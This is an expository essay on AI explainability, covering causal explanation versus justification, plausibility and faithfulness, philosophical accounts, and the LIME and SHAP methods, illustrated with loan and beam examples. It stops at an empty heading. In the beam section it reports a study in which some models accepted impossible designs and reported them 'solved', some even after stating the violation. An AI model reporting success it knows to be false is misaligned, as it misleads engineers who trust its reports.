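# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of an AI system's outputs

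## Three questions people ask when they ask for an explanation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text, in a way that depends on numerical weights it learns in training (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Most models that people converse with produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Whatever the model returns is its output, which may be an answer, a score, a recommendation, code or, where the model controls other software, an action. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines "output" just as broadly for all AI systems. The output is an approval or a denial for a loan application, and it can be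 the navigation itself for an automated car.

Nobody can determine the reasons for an output by inspecting a model's weights. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the models black boxes for this reason, and uses "explainability" for secondary methods that try to establish why a model produced a particular output. Most users simply type "explain this" and get a reply. Phillips and colleagues count as an explanation any evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or to the process behind it, whether or not it is correct, informative or intelligible. Nearly every reply qualifies by that standard. Whether it satisfies the person who asked depends on which of at least three questions they wanted answered.

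### What "explain this" can mean

When a bank's system turns down a loan application, a developer who suspects a bug wants to know what in the system and in the application led to the refusal. The loan officer who has to sign the letter wants to know whether the refusal is right, that is, whether the applicant is a bad risk. The applicant may only want to know what she could change before applying again, or on what grounds she could object.

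The developer is asking for a causal explanation, an account of what made the system produce this output. Philosophers disagree about what such an account must contain, but the ordinary sense is enough for tracing a bug. The loan officer is asking for a justification, which gives reasons to think the output is correct, whatever made the system produce it. Miller (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He says a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was actually reached.

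The cause of a belief or an answer can be entirely different from the reasons that justify it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention somebody who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, which would go away without it, but does not justify it. Conversely, a system can reach a correct answer through a spurious pattern in its training data, and a competent person can then give excellent reasons for the answer that played no part in producing it.

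Researchers use "explanation" and "justification" inconsistently, both within and across fields. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as part of justification. An explanation identifies the factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows that the decision was right and just. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found that some researchers treat the two words as synonyms and others as separate categories. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the field has no broadly agreed definition even of "explanation".

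Wachter and colleagues set out to answer the applicant's question. They give explanations three aims: to help a person understand why a system reached a decision, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result. Their list splits the applicant's question in two and has no separate place for the loan officer's, which makes sense because they write from the standpoint of the person affected by the decision. They propose a counterfactual statement, such as "The bank refused the loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year; had she earned £45,000, the system would have approved it." More generally, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same. Producing such a statement does not require opening the black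 box. The applicant learns what to aim for, and the developer also gets a thin causal explanation. The statement does not answer the loan officer's question, because it does not show whether £45,000 is a sensible threshold.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance *What goes into an explanation?* divides explanations more finely, into six kinds: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The responsibility explanation covers who built and runs a system and where a person can seek redress. It matters a good deal to someone who wants to object, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

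Researchers have started to measure how well explanations serve the loan officer's purpose. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's stated reasoning helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Raters judge each answer twice, once on its own and once with the justification attached. The researchers then sort the cases into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the judgment without the justification was right. The score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups. If a model is right nine times in ten, a rater who accepts every answer is also right nine times in ten, but scores only 0.5, which is chance level, because each group counts equally.

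A more accurate model does not automatically write reasons that are easier to check. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because of their scores on wrong answers. The raters were language models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 undergraduates in a separate check on 40 competition mathematics problems. The tested models are also no longer the newest, so the exact ranking should not carry much weight. Still, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without any justification and 80.9% with one.

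### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can also be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to the reader, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing the two, and credited the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still applies both terms to highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps the reader achieve some goal.

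An explanation can be plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation comes from a separate component that developers trained to imitate explanations written by people, it will read well, but nothing will tie it to the computation behind the prediction, and the judge will have no way to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably because an explanation that looked bad would at least make the judge cautious.

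Letting the model write its own explanation does not remove the problem. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on affordable housing, asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. Because the request can change the answer, even a coherent rationale that agrees with the answer can hardly show how the model would have chosen without being asked for one.

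An explanation can also be faithful to a mistaken process, which is why Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) gives an example from Llama-3.3 70B, an older model. Given a beam on two supports, the model left out the equation that balances moments and assumed that each support carried half the load. But the load sat directly over one support, which therefore carried all of it. If the model got its numbers the way its working shows, the working is a faithful account of a wrong calculation, and a useful one because it shows the bad assumption.

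An explanation can help people without being at all faithful. In another imaginary example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what influenced the model. Testing whether an explanation helps readers decide what to believe therefore cannot replace testing whether it correctly reports what caused the output.

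Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its intended use.

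### A beam that should have failed

This fictitious example is small enough to check by hand. An engineer asks an AI assistant to check a simply supported beam, which rests on a support at each end and is free to rotate there. The span *L* is 6 m and the load *w* is 10 kN/m along the whole length. The section modulus, the property of the cross-section that relates bending moment to stress, is 300 cm³. The allowable stress is 140 MPa.

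The largest bending moment in such a beam is *wL²*/8 = 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kN·m. Dividing by the section modulus gives a stress of 150 MPa. That exceeds 140 MPa, so the beam fails. The assistant instead used *wL²*/12, the formula for a beam whose ends cannot rotate. It got 30 kN·m and 100 MPa, so it passed the beam.

The best current models would probably not fail on a beam this simple. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models much harder two-span beams, half of which were impossible designs because they carried more than their collapse load. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved all 20 valid designs and rejected all 20 impossible ones. Other capable models behaved more oddly. For example, Opus 5 also solved all 20 valid designs, but it rejected only one of the impossible ones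 and reported the rest as "solved".

Yang and Wang then looked at 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible beam or an impossible spinning disk. Of these, 27 stated the violation, or gave a limit below the stated load or speed, and still reported success. In 21 others, the answer depended on a stronger cross-section at the middle support than standard theory allows, although the original problem text only implied that rule. An engineer who read only the reported status would have missed these problems.

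Suppose the engineer with the 6 m beam asks the assistant to explain its verdict. It might return any of four things.

| Explanation | Question it addresses | Does it expose the wrong formula? |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent paragraph | Why believe the result | No |
| A correct citation of the clause that sets the allowable stress | Why believe one premise of the result | No |
| Scores for the words of the prompt that mattered most | What caused the result | At best a hint |
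| The calculation sheet | Why believe the result, and what to correct; also what caused it, if the assistant worked from the sheet | Yes, to a reader who knows the right formula |

The paragraph might read: "The beam spans 6 m under a uniform load. Its bending stress is about 100 MPa, comfortably below the allowable 140 MPa, so the section is adequate." The wording would seem normal to an engineer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes a model's answer to "why?" as another generated output, conditioned on the earlier answer, that tells a story about the subject matter and contains no trace of the mechanism. The paragraph may still sound like an account of what the assistant did. A suspicious engineer could multiply 100 MPa by 300 cm³, get 30 kN·m and see that this is too low, but she would then be redoing the check herself, which she could have done without the paragraph.

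With the citation, everything is in order as far as it goes. The clause exists and it does set the limit at 140 MPa. But the verdict rests on a comparison between two numbers, and the citation supports the one that was never in doubt. (Whether the assistant consulted the clause at all or added it afterwards is a further matter, and needs tests of its own.)

The word scores are a feature attribution, a set of numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. If the highest scores fall on the span, the load and the section modulus, the check could still be wrong, because a correct check would show the same pattern. Under either formula the stress grows in proportion to the load and with the square of the span, so a span 1% longer adds about 2% to the stress whether the divisor is 8 or 12. A score near zero for "simply supported" would suggest that the assistant had ignored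 the supports, but a high score would be only weak evidence of a correct check, because the assistant could have given weight to those words and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

Only the sheet contains the line *M* = *wL²*/12, a few rows below the words "simply supported". An engineer who remembers the correct formula will find the mistake in seconds, but someone who doesn't will see a tidy page that ends in a pass. Once the engineer finds it, she has no reason to believe the result, because the sheet is the only argument offered for the verdict. This is true even if the sheet is unfaithful and the assistant wrote it after settling on the verdict. Faithfulness does matter to the question of cause, since a sheet written afterwards may show a formula that the assistant never used.

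The sheet also lets the engineer correct the error. She replaces the 12 with an 8, gets 150 MPa, and can work out that the beam needs a section modulus of about 322 cm³, or a load of no more than 9.3 kN/m. The faulty assistant would have failed the beam only at loads above 14 kN/m, so a counterfactual statement from it, of the kind Wachter and colleagues recommend, would have misled her. The statement would have been true and faithful to the assistant, but anyone who relied on it to load the real beam to 13 kN/m would put the steel at 195 MPa.

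## Philosophical accounts of explanation and the case for doing without one

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over what an explanation has to contain, and a bank explaining a refused loan would have to do something different under each of their accounts. In an invented example, the bank's system subtracts an applicant's yearly debt payments from her yearly income and approves the loan if the remainder is at least one and a half times the sum she wants. She earns £30,000, pays £6,000 a year on existing debts and asks for £20,000. Her remainder is £24,000, but she needs £30,000, so the system refuses the loan.

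### Derivation from a general law

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. The premises must include statements about the particular circumstances and at least one general law that is necessary for the deduction. On this view an explanation has the same form as a prediction and differs only in whether one already knows the outcome.

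If a company's rule can count as a law, the bank can meet this standard with a line of arithmetic, because the rule and the applicant's three figures together entail the refusal.

Every neural network also meets this standard, because a network is a fixed set of numerical operations, so its weights and the applicant's data entail the output exactly. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this kind of openness. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know why the bank refused the application. A person can work through a simple linear model from start to finish, and an expert can inspect a long list of rules piece by piece, though not all at once. People can do neither with a deep network, even though every step in it is on record.

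One can also deduce a cause from its effect, but the effect does not explain the cause. Buijsman (2022) repeats a standard example in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI). One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. Now suppose the bank's system stamps the code D7 on every file it refuses for lack of funds. A customer service department might send out the sound deduction "All files with code D7 end in refusal, and yours carries code D7", but this does not explain the refusal, because the system adds the stamp afterwards.

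### Causes that make a difference

James Woodward's 2003 account excludes the stamp. It relies on interventions, which are changes to one variable that leave the other causes of the outcome alone. An explanation of why a variable *Y* has the value *y* needs a generalization that relates changes in some variable *X* to changes in *Y*, and a statement of *X*'s actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalization must give *y* when an intervention sets *X* to its actual value, and it must correctly give a different value of *Y* when an intervention sets *X* to at least one other value.

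Deleting D7 from the file would not get the applicant the loan, but raising her income to £36,000, paying off her debts or asking for only £16,000 would. An AI system would therefore have to come with a rule that stays right when the inputs change. Buijsman adapts the definition to a black box *b* and a rule *G*. The rule has to match *b*'s output on the actual input, within a chosen margin of error, and on at least one input for which *b* returns a different output.

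Wachter and colleagues ask only for a counterfactual statement, which describes one changed case and gives no rule. Buijsman thinks a single case explains only to the extent that it suggests a rule. If a baseball breaks a window, it helps to hear that a slower ball would have left the glass intact, because everybody can infer the rule from that case. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped short, but hearing this would help few listeners understand why the window broke.

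With trained models, the missing rule can be impossible to guess. One image classifier mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Extracted rules can also have gaps. LORE, a tool that extracts rules from black boxes, might report that the system refuses a clerk under 26 who has an income of 800 and no car, and that an income above 900 would lead to approval, without covering incomes between 800 and 900.

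Once a rule qualifies as an explanation, Buijsman ranks it by depth. A rule is deeper if it has more abstract variables, covers more cases or is more accurate. For example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is deeper than "because it was scarlet", since it also correctly predicts pecking at crimson cards. But a rule can be too abstract. "Because the pigeon met something stimulating", where the stimulus could be a red card, food or an electrical signal to the brain, is even more abstract but explains less. The bank's equivalent would be "you did not meet our lending criteria". The glass box is at the other extreme, a perfectly accurate generalization whose variables are far too concrete for anyone to use.

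### Why this rather than that

An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" has not said what they are comparing the refusal with. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen analysed an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On his account, a why-question has three parts: the fact in question, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard of relevance. Peter Lipton held that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the events that led to the second not happening.

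Miller's survey of the social sciences supports the idea that ordinary people explain in this way. According to Yao's (2021) summary of the survey in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, people prefer explanations that draw contrasts, pick out only a few causes, and do not find a statistical generalization alone satisfying.

The applicant can ask at least three such questions. The first is why the bank refused her rather than approved her. She was £6,000 short, and any of the three changes above would have closed the gap. The second is why it refused her and not a colleague who earns the same, wants the same sum and has no debts. Only her debts explain that, because the two have the same income and requested the same sum. The third is why the bank refused outright when it could have offered her £16,000. Her figures don't explain that. The bank refused outright because somebody there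 designed the system to answer only yes or no to the sum requested.

A system that met this standard would have to let the person choose the comparison. Buijsman points out that two widely used attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, provide no way to specify one, and that such tools often use the model's average output instead. The person may not be interested in how she compares with the average applicant.

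### Explanations for a particular audience

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system or decision as explainable, in a given conversation, to the extent that the explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes at hand. Whether a system is explainable therefore has no answer until an audience and a purpose are specified. On this view, understanding is an ability, so someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but cannot work out why a particular computer has stopped working does not understand computers.

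The same rule can therefore explain the refused loan well for one person and poorly for another. An applicant who needs money this month can infer from it that she should ask for £16,000. An officer who can overrule the system needs to know how borrowers just below the cutoff have repaid, which the rule does not contain. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs the pattern of decisions across thousands of applicants.

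Besold and Uckelman (2018) argued similarly in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. The question "Why is that car red?" may call for an answer about wavelength in a physics class, but in a conversation about the owner's tastes, the answer may be that the dealer had no other colour. They accept that "the algorithm said no" gives a reason for a refusal but deny that it explains the refusal, just as "because I said so" does not explain to a child why there is no second sweet. They require a practical explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true.

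Nyrup and Robinson do not require a good explanation to be true, and they accept an awkward consequence. If an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, the relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then information about the stars would be a good explanation. They reply that this is hardly ever the only purpose, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They would rather have people argue openly about which purposes matter than let a definition of explanation settle the question unnoticed.

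This seems right as far as it goes, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the purpose. A letter that only calms the applicant would fail the definition because it supports no inference, but one that lets her give her family a tidy and false account of the refusal could pass, if that were all anyone wanted from it.

Yao also thinks that different people need different explanations, but sorts them by what the explainer is trying to change. A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model contributed to one output, and an expectation explanation describes how the model generally behaves. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. A role explanation defends using the model for the job at all, and the bank's use of it may be what the applicant really objects to. Yao would like people to call most current methods "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody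 mistakes the start of an investigation for a full explanation.

Some of these kinds depend on others. For Yao, an explication must rest on an accurate diagnosis of the model, however well the listener understands it. Pragmatism does not require this in general, and Zerilli argues that explanations can often do without such a diagnosis.

### Human reasons as the yardstick

Zerilli restricts himself to explanations that purport to justify a decision. By this he means that they give somebody who knows the standards of the field enough to judge whether the decision was a good one. He argues that two properties will often suffice. The explanation should be brief, typically because it uses the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and aims, and it should let people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. (How to measure the second property is a subject of its own.)

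A town council that bans tall buildings might explain that it wants to protect the local recreation areas and believes the ban will do so. Residents can dispute that explanation without scans of the councillors' brains. Similarly, suppose a parole tool rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone who knows this can predict how it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7. If the tool linked high risk to Hispanic heritage, or to a sibling's conviction for picketing, a prisoner could challenge his rating on that basis without knowing more about the network.

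This position rests on an argument from parity. The machine does a job that a person used to do, and a person's stated reasons, like an explanation of the machine's output, drastically simplify a process that nobody can observe in full. If such reasons are good enough for judging a human decision, they should be good enough for judging a machine's, unless there is a particular objection to them in the machine's case.

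Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the same comparison in *Justifiability and AI* but draw a different lesson. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not try to find out what really motivated her. They take this to show that motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, matter less than normative reasons, which count in favour of the act.

They argue that computed explanations are meant to provide motivating reasons but do not, and do not reliably track normative reasons either. In their view, people should therefore supply the normative reasons themselves by giving an ethical defence of the benefits and harms of using the system. This sense of "justification" is wider than reasons to think an output is correct.

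The parity argument is weaker than it looks. Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives. He sees no basis for thinking that a machine's reasons would be less faithful, partly because the systems he has in mind are too simple to deceive anyone. Those systems are networks, such as the parole tool, that learn from labelled examples, so his assurance does not extend to a language model that composes its own account. Besold and Uckelman also challenge the human side of the comparison, noting that people are good at inventing reasons after the fact and that we generally do not count these as adequate explanations.

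Motives matter even in court, and Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. An appeal court can leave motives unexamined because it presumes they were proper and because improper ones sometimes come to light. But an applicant is unlikely to discover the equivalent of a bribe in a bank's system unless somebody has examined what the system responds to.

One of Zerilli's own cases shows what prediction alone can miss. It involves a hypothetical tool for predicting reoffending that has no data on race but uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores quite well. Zerilli calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable. On Woodward's account it does not explain the scores, because the tool has no race input to change. Both verdicts are reasonable, because a campaigner could learn something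 important about the tool's effects from the explanation, but a prisoner who relied on it would be disputing a factor that the tool never used.

### The case for tested reliability

If explanations are this hard to get right, perhaps people can do without them. According to London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, justifying a recommendation in the traditional sense requires the expert to show how it is based on the field's principles and a model of its causal relations. Medicine often has no such causal model. Paracetamol, an example from Babic and colleagues, has relieved pain for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them.

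London's argument is also a moral one. If a hospital turns down the more accurate system because it prefers one it can explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they did not need. Anyone who demands explanations has to justify that harm to those patients, and wanting to know why is a weak justification.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) turned the idea into a theory of when people may believe an AI system. Buijsman (2026) describes the theory in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and then argues against it. On this theory, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends on expert knowledge and on how people built and maintain the system, as well as on test scores. A program designed to detect criminality from faces could do well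 on a test and still be unreliable, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

Maya Krishnan (2020) made a similar case about discrimination. One can find out whether a system treats groups differently by comparing its outcomes across them, and techniques for correcting a bias do not require understanding the model.

Some clinicians seem to agree in practice. Nyrup and Robinson describe a project in which Sendak and colleagues built and deployed a tool to detect sepsis. The clinicians were not interested in interpreting the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would have been the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support.

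Cynthia Rudin (2019) replies that people often do not have to choose between a black box and a worse system. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules, over a black box with a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, the black box would not be needed. Otherwise, the second model is wrong about some cases, and the person reading the explanation cannot tell which. Zerilli answers that simplifying an explanation does no harm in itself, so long as the explanation predicts well. That is fair for judging a system's general behavior, but less so for explaining a decision about one applicant, whose case may be one where the two models disagree.

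It is unclear how much accuracy is lost by following Rudin's approach. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within a year. The model is a linear function of only nine inputs, and it was right for 88% of patients in data kept aside for validation, some of it from another hospital. It also correctly predicted the recovery of seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. Eight patients are very few, but the case shows that predictions on which a life may depend can be made without a black box.

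Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models wherever people can build them. But for images, text and large medical records, an equally good simple model may be hard to find or may not exist. Rudin's reply is therefore strong for the loan, where the data are a few meaningful columns, but of little use to someone who wants an answer from a large language model.

### A case unlike those tested

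A reliability figure is an average over the cases in the test, so a system can score well overall and still be unreliable for a small group. Suppose a bank tests its system on 1,000 past applicants, of whom 20 were self-employed. The system could be wrong about all 20 and right about everyone else, and it would still be 98% accurate.

An explanation can help people anticipate such failures. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts congestion at a junction from one set of pixels in the city's traffic cameras. Three versions of this system could use different pixels and still have identical test scores. If the pixels show the turn-off on to a main road that leads to the junction, an engineer can work out that the forecast might fail when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the rule is just as simple, but she cannot tell what might make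 it fail. If they are scattered over several cameras, she cannot even tell what the system is tracking.

Zerilli gives the example of a system that might find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. If a hospital then used the system to decide who could safely go home, asthmatics would lose the treatment that made them low-risk. Testing the system on old records would not reveal the problem, because those patients did get the treatment. The correlation alone would not reveal it either. Someone has to see that the system relies on asthma and also know how hospitals treat asthmatics.

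Defenders of reliability can say that drugs raise the same difficulty. Patients in a trial are never quite like later patients, and regulators respond with more trials and monitoring, mostly without waiting to learn how the drug works. Durán and Jongsma can add that their notion of reliability already includes expert knowledge. This reply works for the program that reads faces, because everybody knows that its input is a face. It works less well for asthma, where experts can object only once they know which of many inputs the system is using and in which direction each one shifts the output. Reliability in this richer sense seems to need at least a partial causal explanation. Without one, people discover errors by accident or through very extensive testing. Buijsman cites the case of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

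### A person who contests one decision

The reliability argument is weakest for the refused applicant. If the bank tells her that its system is right 95% of the time, she still does not know whether it was wrong about her.

Buijsman reads the argument as a version of John Rawls's imperfect procedural justice. A procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and a single decision is justified if it comes from consistent use of that procedure. Criminal trials are the usual example. But trials can be appealed, and appeal courts often check whether the lower court followed the procedure. So even on this view, the applicant needs some information about her own case. If a clerk typed £3,000 instead of £30,000, the bank has not applied its procedure to her, and no accuracy figure would reveal the mistake.

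In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that a satisfactory explanation names a factor that made a difference to the decision, in as much detail as the recipient's purpose requires. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application and says the reason was the applicant's lack of long-term loan history. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to apply again. An applicant who wants to judge whether the decision was fair also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because it is correlated with wealth.

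At that point she is asking for the system's reasons, and Taylor doubts that it has any, just as a cloud has no reasons for raining. This is one of three difficulties that Taylor raises for a right to explanation, apart from the question of what the law grants. Another is that nobody may be able to extract the difference-making factors from a complex system. The last is that the right would require banks and other institutions to be more open than anyone ever asked bank managers to be. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, but concedes that it is unclear how well this would protect people's autonomy or ensure fairness.

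It would do little to protect the applicant. She cannot learn what to change, or whether her own refusal was a mistake, from evidence that the bank's refusals fall evenly across groups. The point about reasons is also inconclusive, because whoever chose what the system would predict and which data it could use can have reasons even if the software cannot. Taylor considers this possibility and objects that companies usually keep such reasons to themselves, but that is an argument for requiring companies to disclose them.

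Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that marks patients down by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anybody who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less, so understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. But the example also gives unintended support to the case for explanation, because it is hard to see how people would discover the rule from outcomes when hospitals do not sort their patients by car. Audits of the kind Krishnan relies on can find a bias only between groups that somebody thought to record.

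Buijsman also criticizes the reliability argument for focusing on the system's accuracy. If outcomes are what matter, accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews and let them reconsider after seeing the verdict of an 86% accurate system. People without the system were right 55.5% of the time, and people with it were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

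These results undermine the inference that an accurate system will lead to good decisions. They do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman admits that the explanations now available typically fall short. He proposes changing the system's role instead. In his view, people should avoid arrangements in which the machine in effect decides and a human checks the output. They can still use an opaque system for support, provided that the human can explain the final decision without referring to the system. In the bank, the loan officer would reach and defend her own view of whether the applicant can repay, perhaps after the system had flagged something in the file.

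Babic and colleagues also hold that people need a defence of the decision more than an account of the machine, but they require less than Buijsman does. They think people can trust a system that nobody can explain if it is reliable and the bank can ethically defend how it works or the results it produces. If no one at the bank can say why this applicant was a bad risk, Babic and colleagues could let the refusal stand, whereas Buijsman would see a strong reason to reorganise the work. That would give the applicant, who thinks the bank has made a mistake about her, someone to argue with.

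## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and inner workings

A loan officer who has to defend a refusal in her own words still needs to decide how much weight to give the system's score. Knowing which information in the applicant's file led to that score helps her decide. Some methods of computing this feed the model altered inputs and record how the output changes, while others measure what happens inside the model. Both kinds of method can provide at most a causal explanation.

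### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain why a program sorted a message into a particular topic, for example, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words missing and runs each copy through the program. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the program's outputs from the words present. The formula is limited to a handful of words, and their coefficients are the explanation.

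LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It chooses the formula *g* that minimises the sum of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where *f* is the program and *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* from the original grows. The user sets *σ*, which determines how far "nearby" extends, and changing it can change the coefficients of *g*.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts that were not in its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knew that headers have nothing to do with religion could see this flaw from the explanation, but not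 from the accuracy figure.

LIME can only explain an output in terms of the features it varies. For images, these are patches of the picture that it switches on and off, so it cannot explain a model that calls every sepia photograph "retro". It also fails if the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the original input. But LIME can measure how badly its formula fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this measurement to the user.

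### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the input features and the winnings are the gap between this output and the model's average output. The share of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

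where *F* is the set of all features and the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The factorials are weights. One gets the same result by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far the output moves when *i* appears.

Another bank's system might give risk points to the applicant who earns £30,000 and pays £6,000 a year on her debts, with more points meaning a worse risk. The points are relative to the average applicant's score, so the value is 0 when neither feature is known. It is 10 with her income alone, 4 with her debts alone, and 20 with both. If income comes first, it adds 10 and debt then adds another 10. If debt comes first, it adds 4 and income then adds 16. Averaging the two orders gives income a share of (10 + 16) / 2 = 13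 and debt a share of (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, which add up to the 20 points. Six of those points arise only when low income and debt occur together, and the rule gives half of them to each.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only division of this additive kind with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, but with a particular choice of weights, LIME estimates Shapley values. The proof establishes how to divide the points once the values *v*(*S*) are fixed, but not whether such a division is what the applicant needs.

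She can learn that her score is 20 points worse than average and that her income accounts for more of this than her debts do. She cannot infer that paying off her debts would remove 7 points, because very different systems lead to the same shares:

| | Income alone | Debt alone | Both | Income's share | Debt's share | Drop if the system no longer knows her debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank | 10 | 4 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
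| A second bank | 13 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| A third bank | 5 | −1 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 15 |

At the third bank, her debts on their own slightly improve her score, yet they still get a share of 7. Even the last column does not show the effect of paying the debts off, because SHAP treats a debt as unknown by averaging over other applicants' debts, whereas paying it off sets it to zero. None of these figures is evidence about whether someone with her income and debts is a bad risk.

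With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so in practice SHAP evaluates only a sample of them. Many versions also simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. They may then combine the applicant's £30,000 income with somebody else's £50,000 of yearly debt payments, and the system's output for this impossible person becomes part of her explanation.

### Where attributions fail

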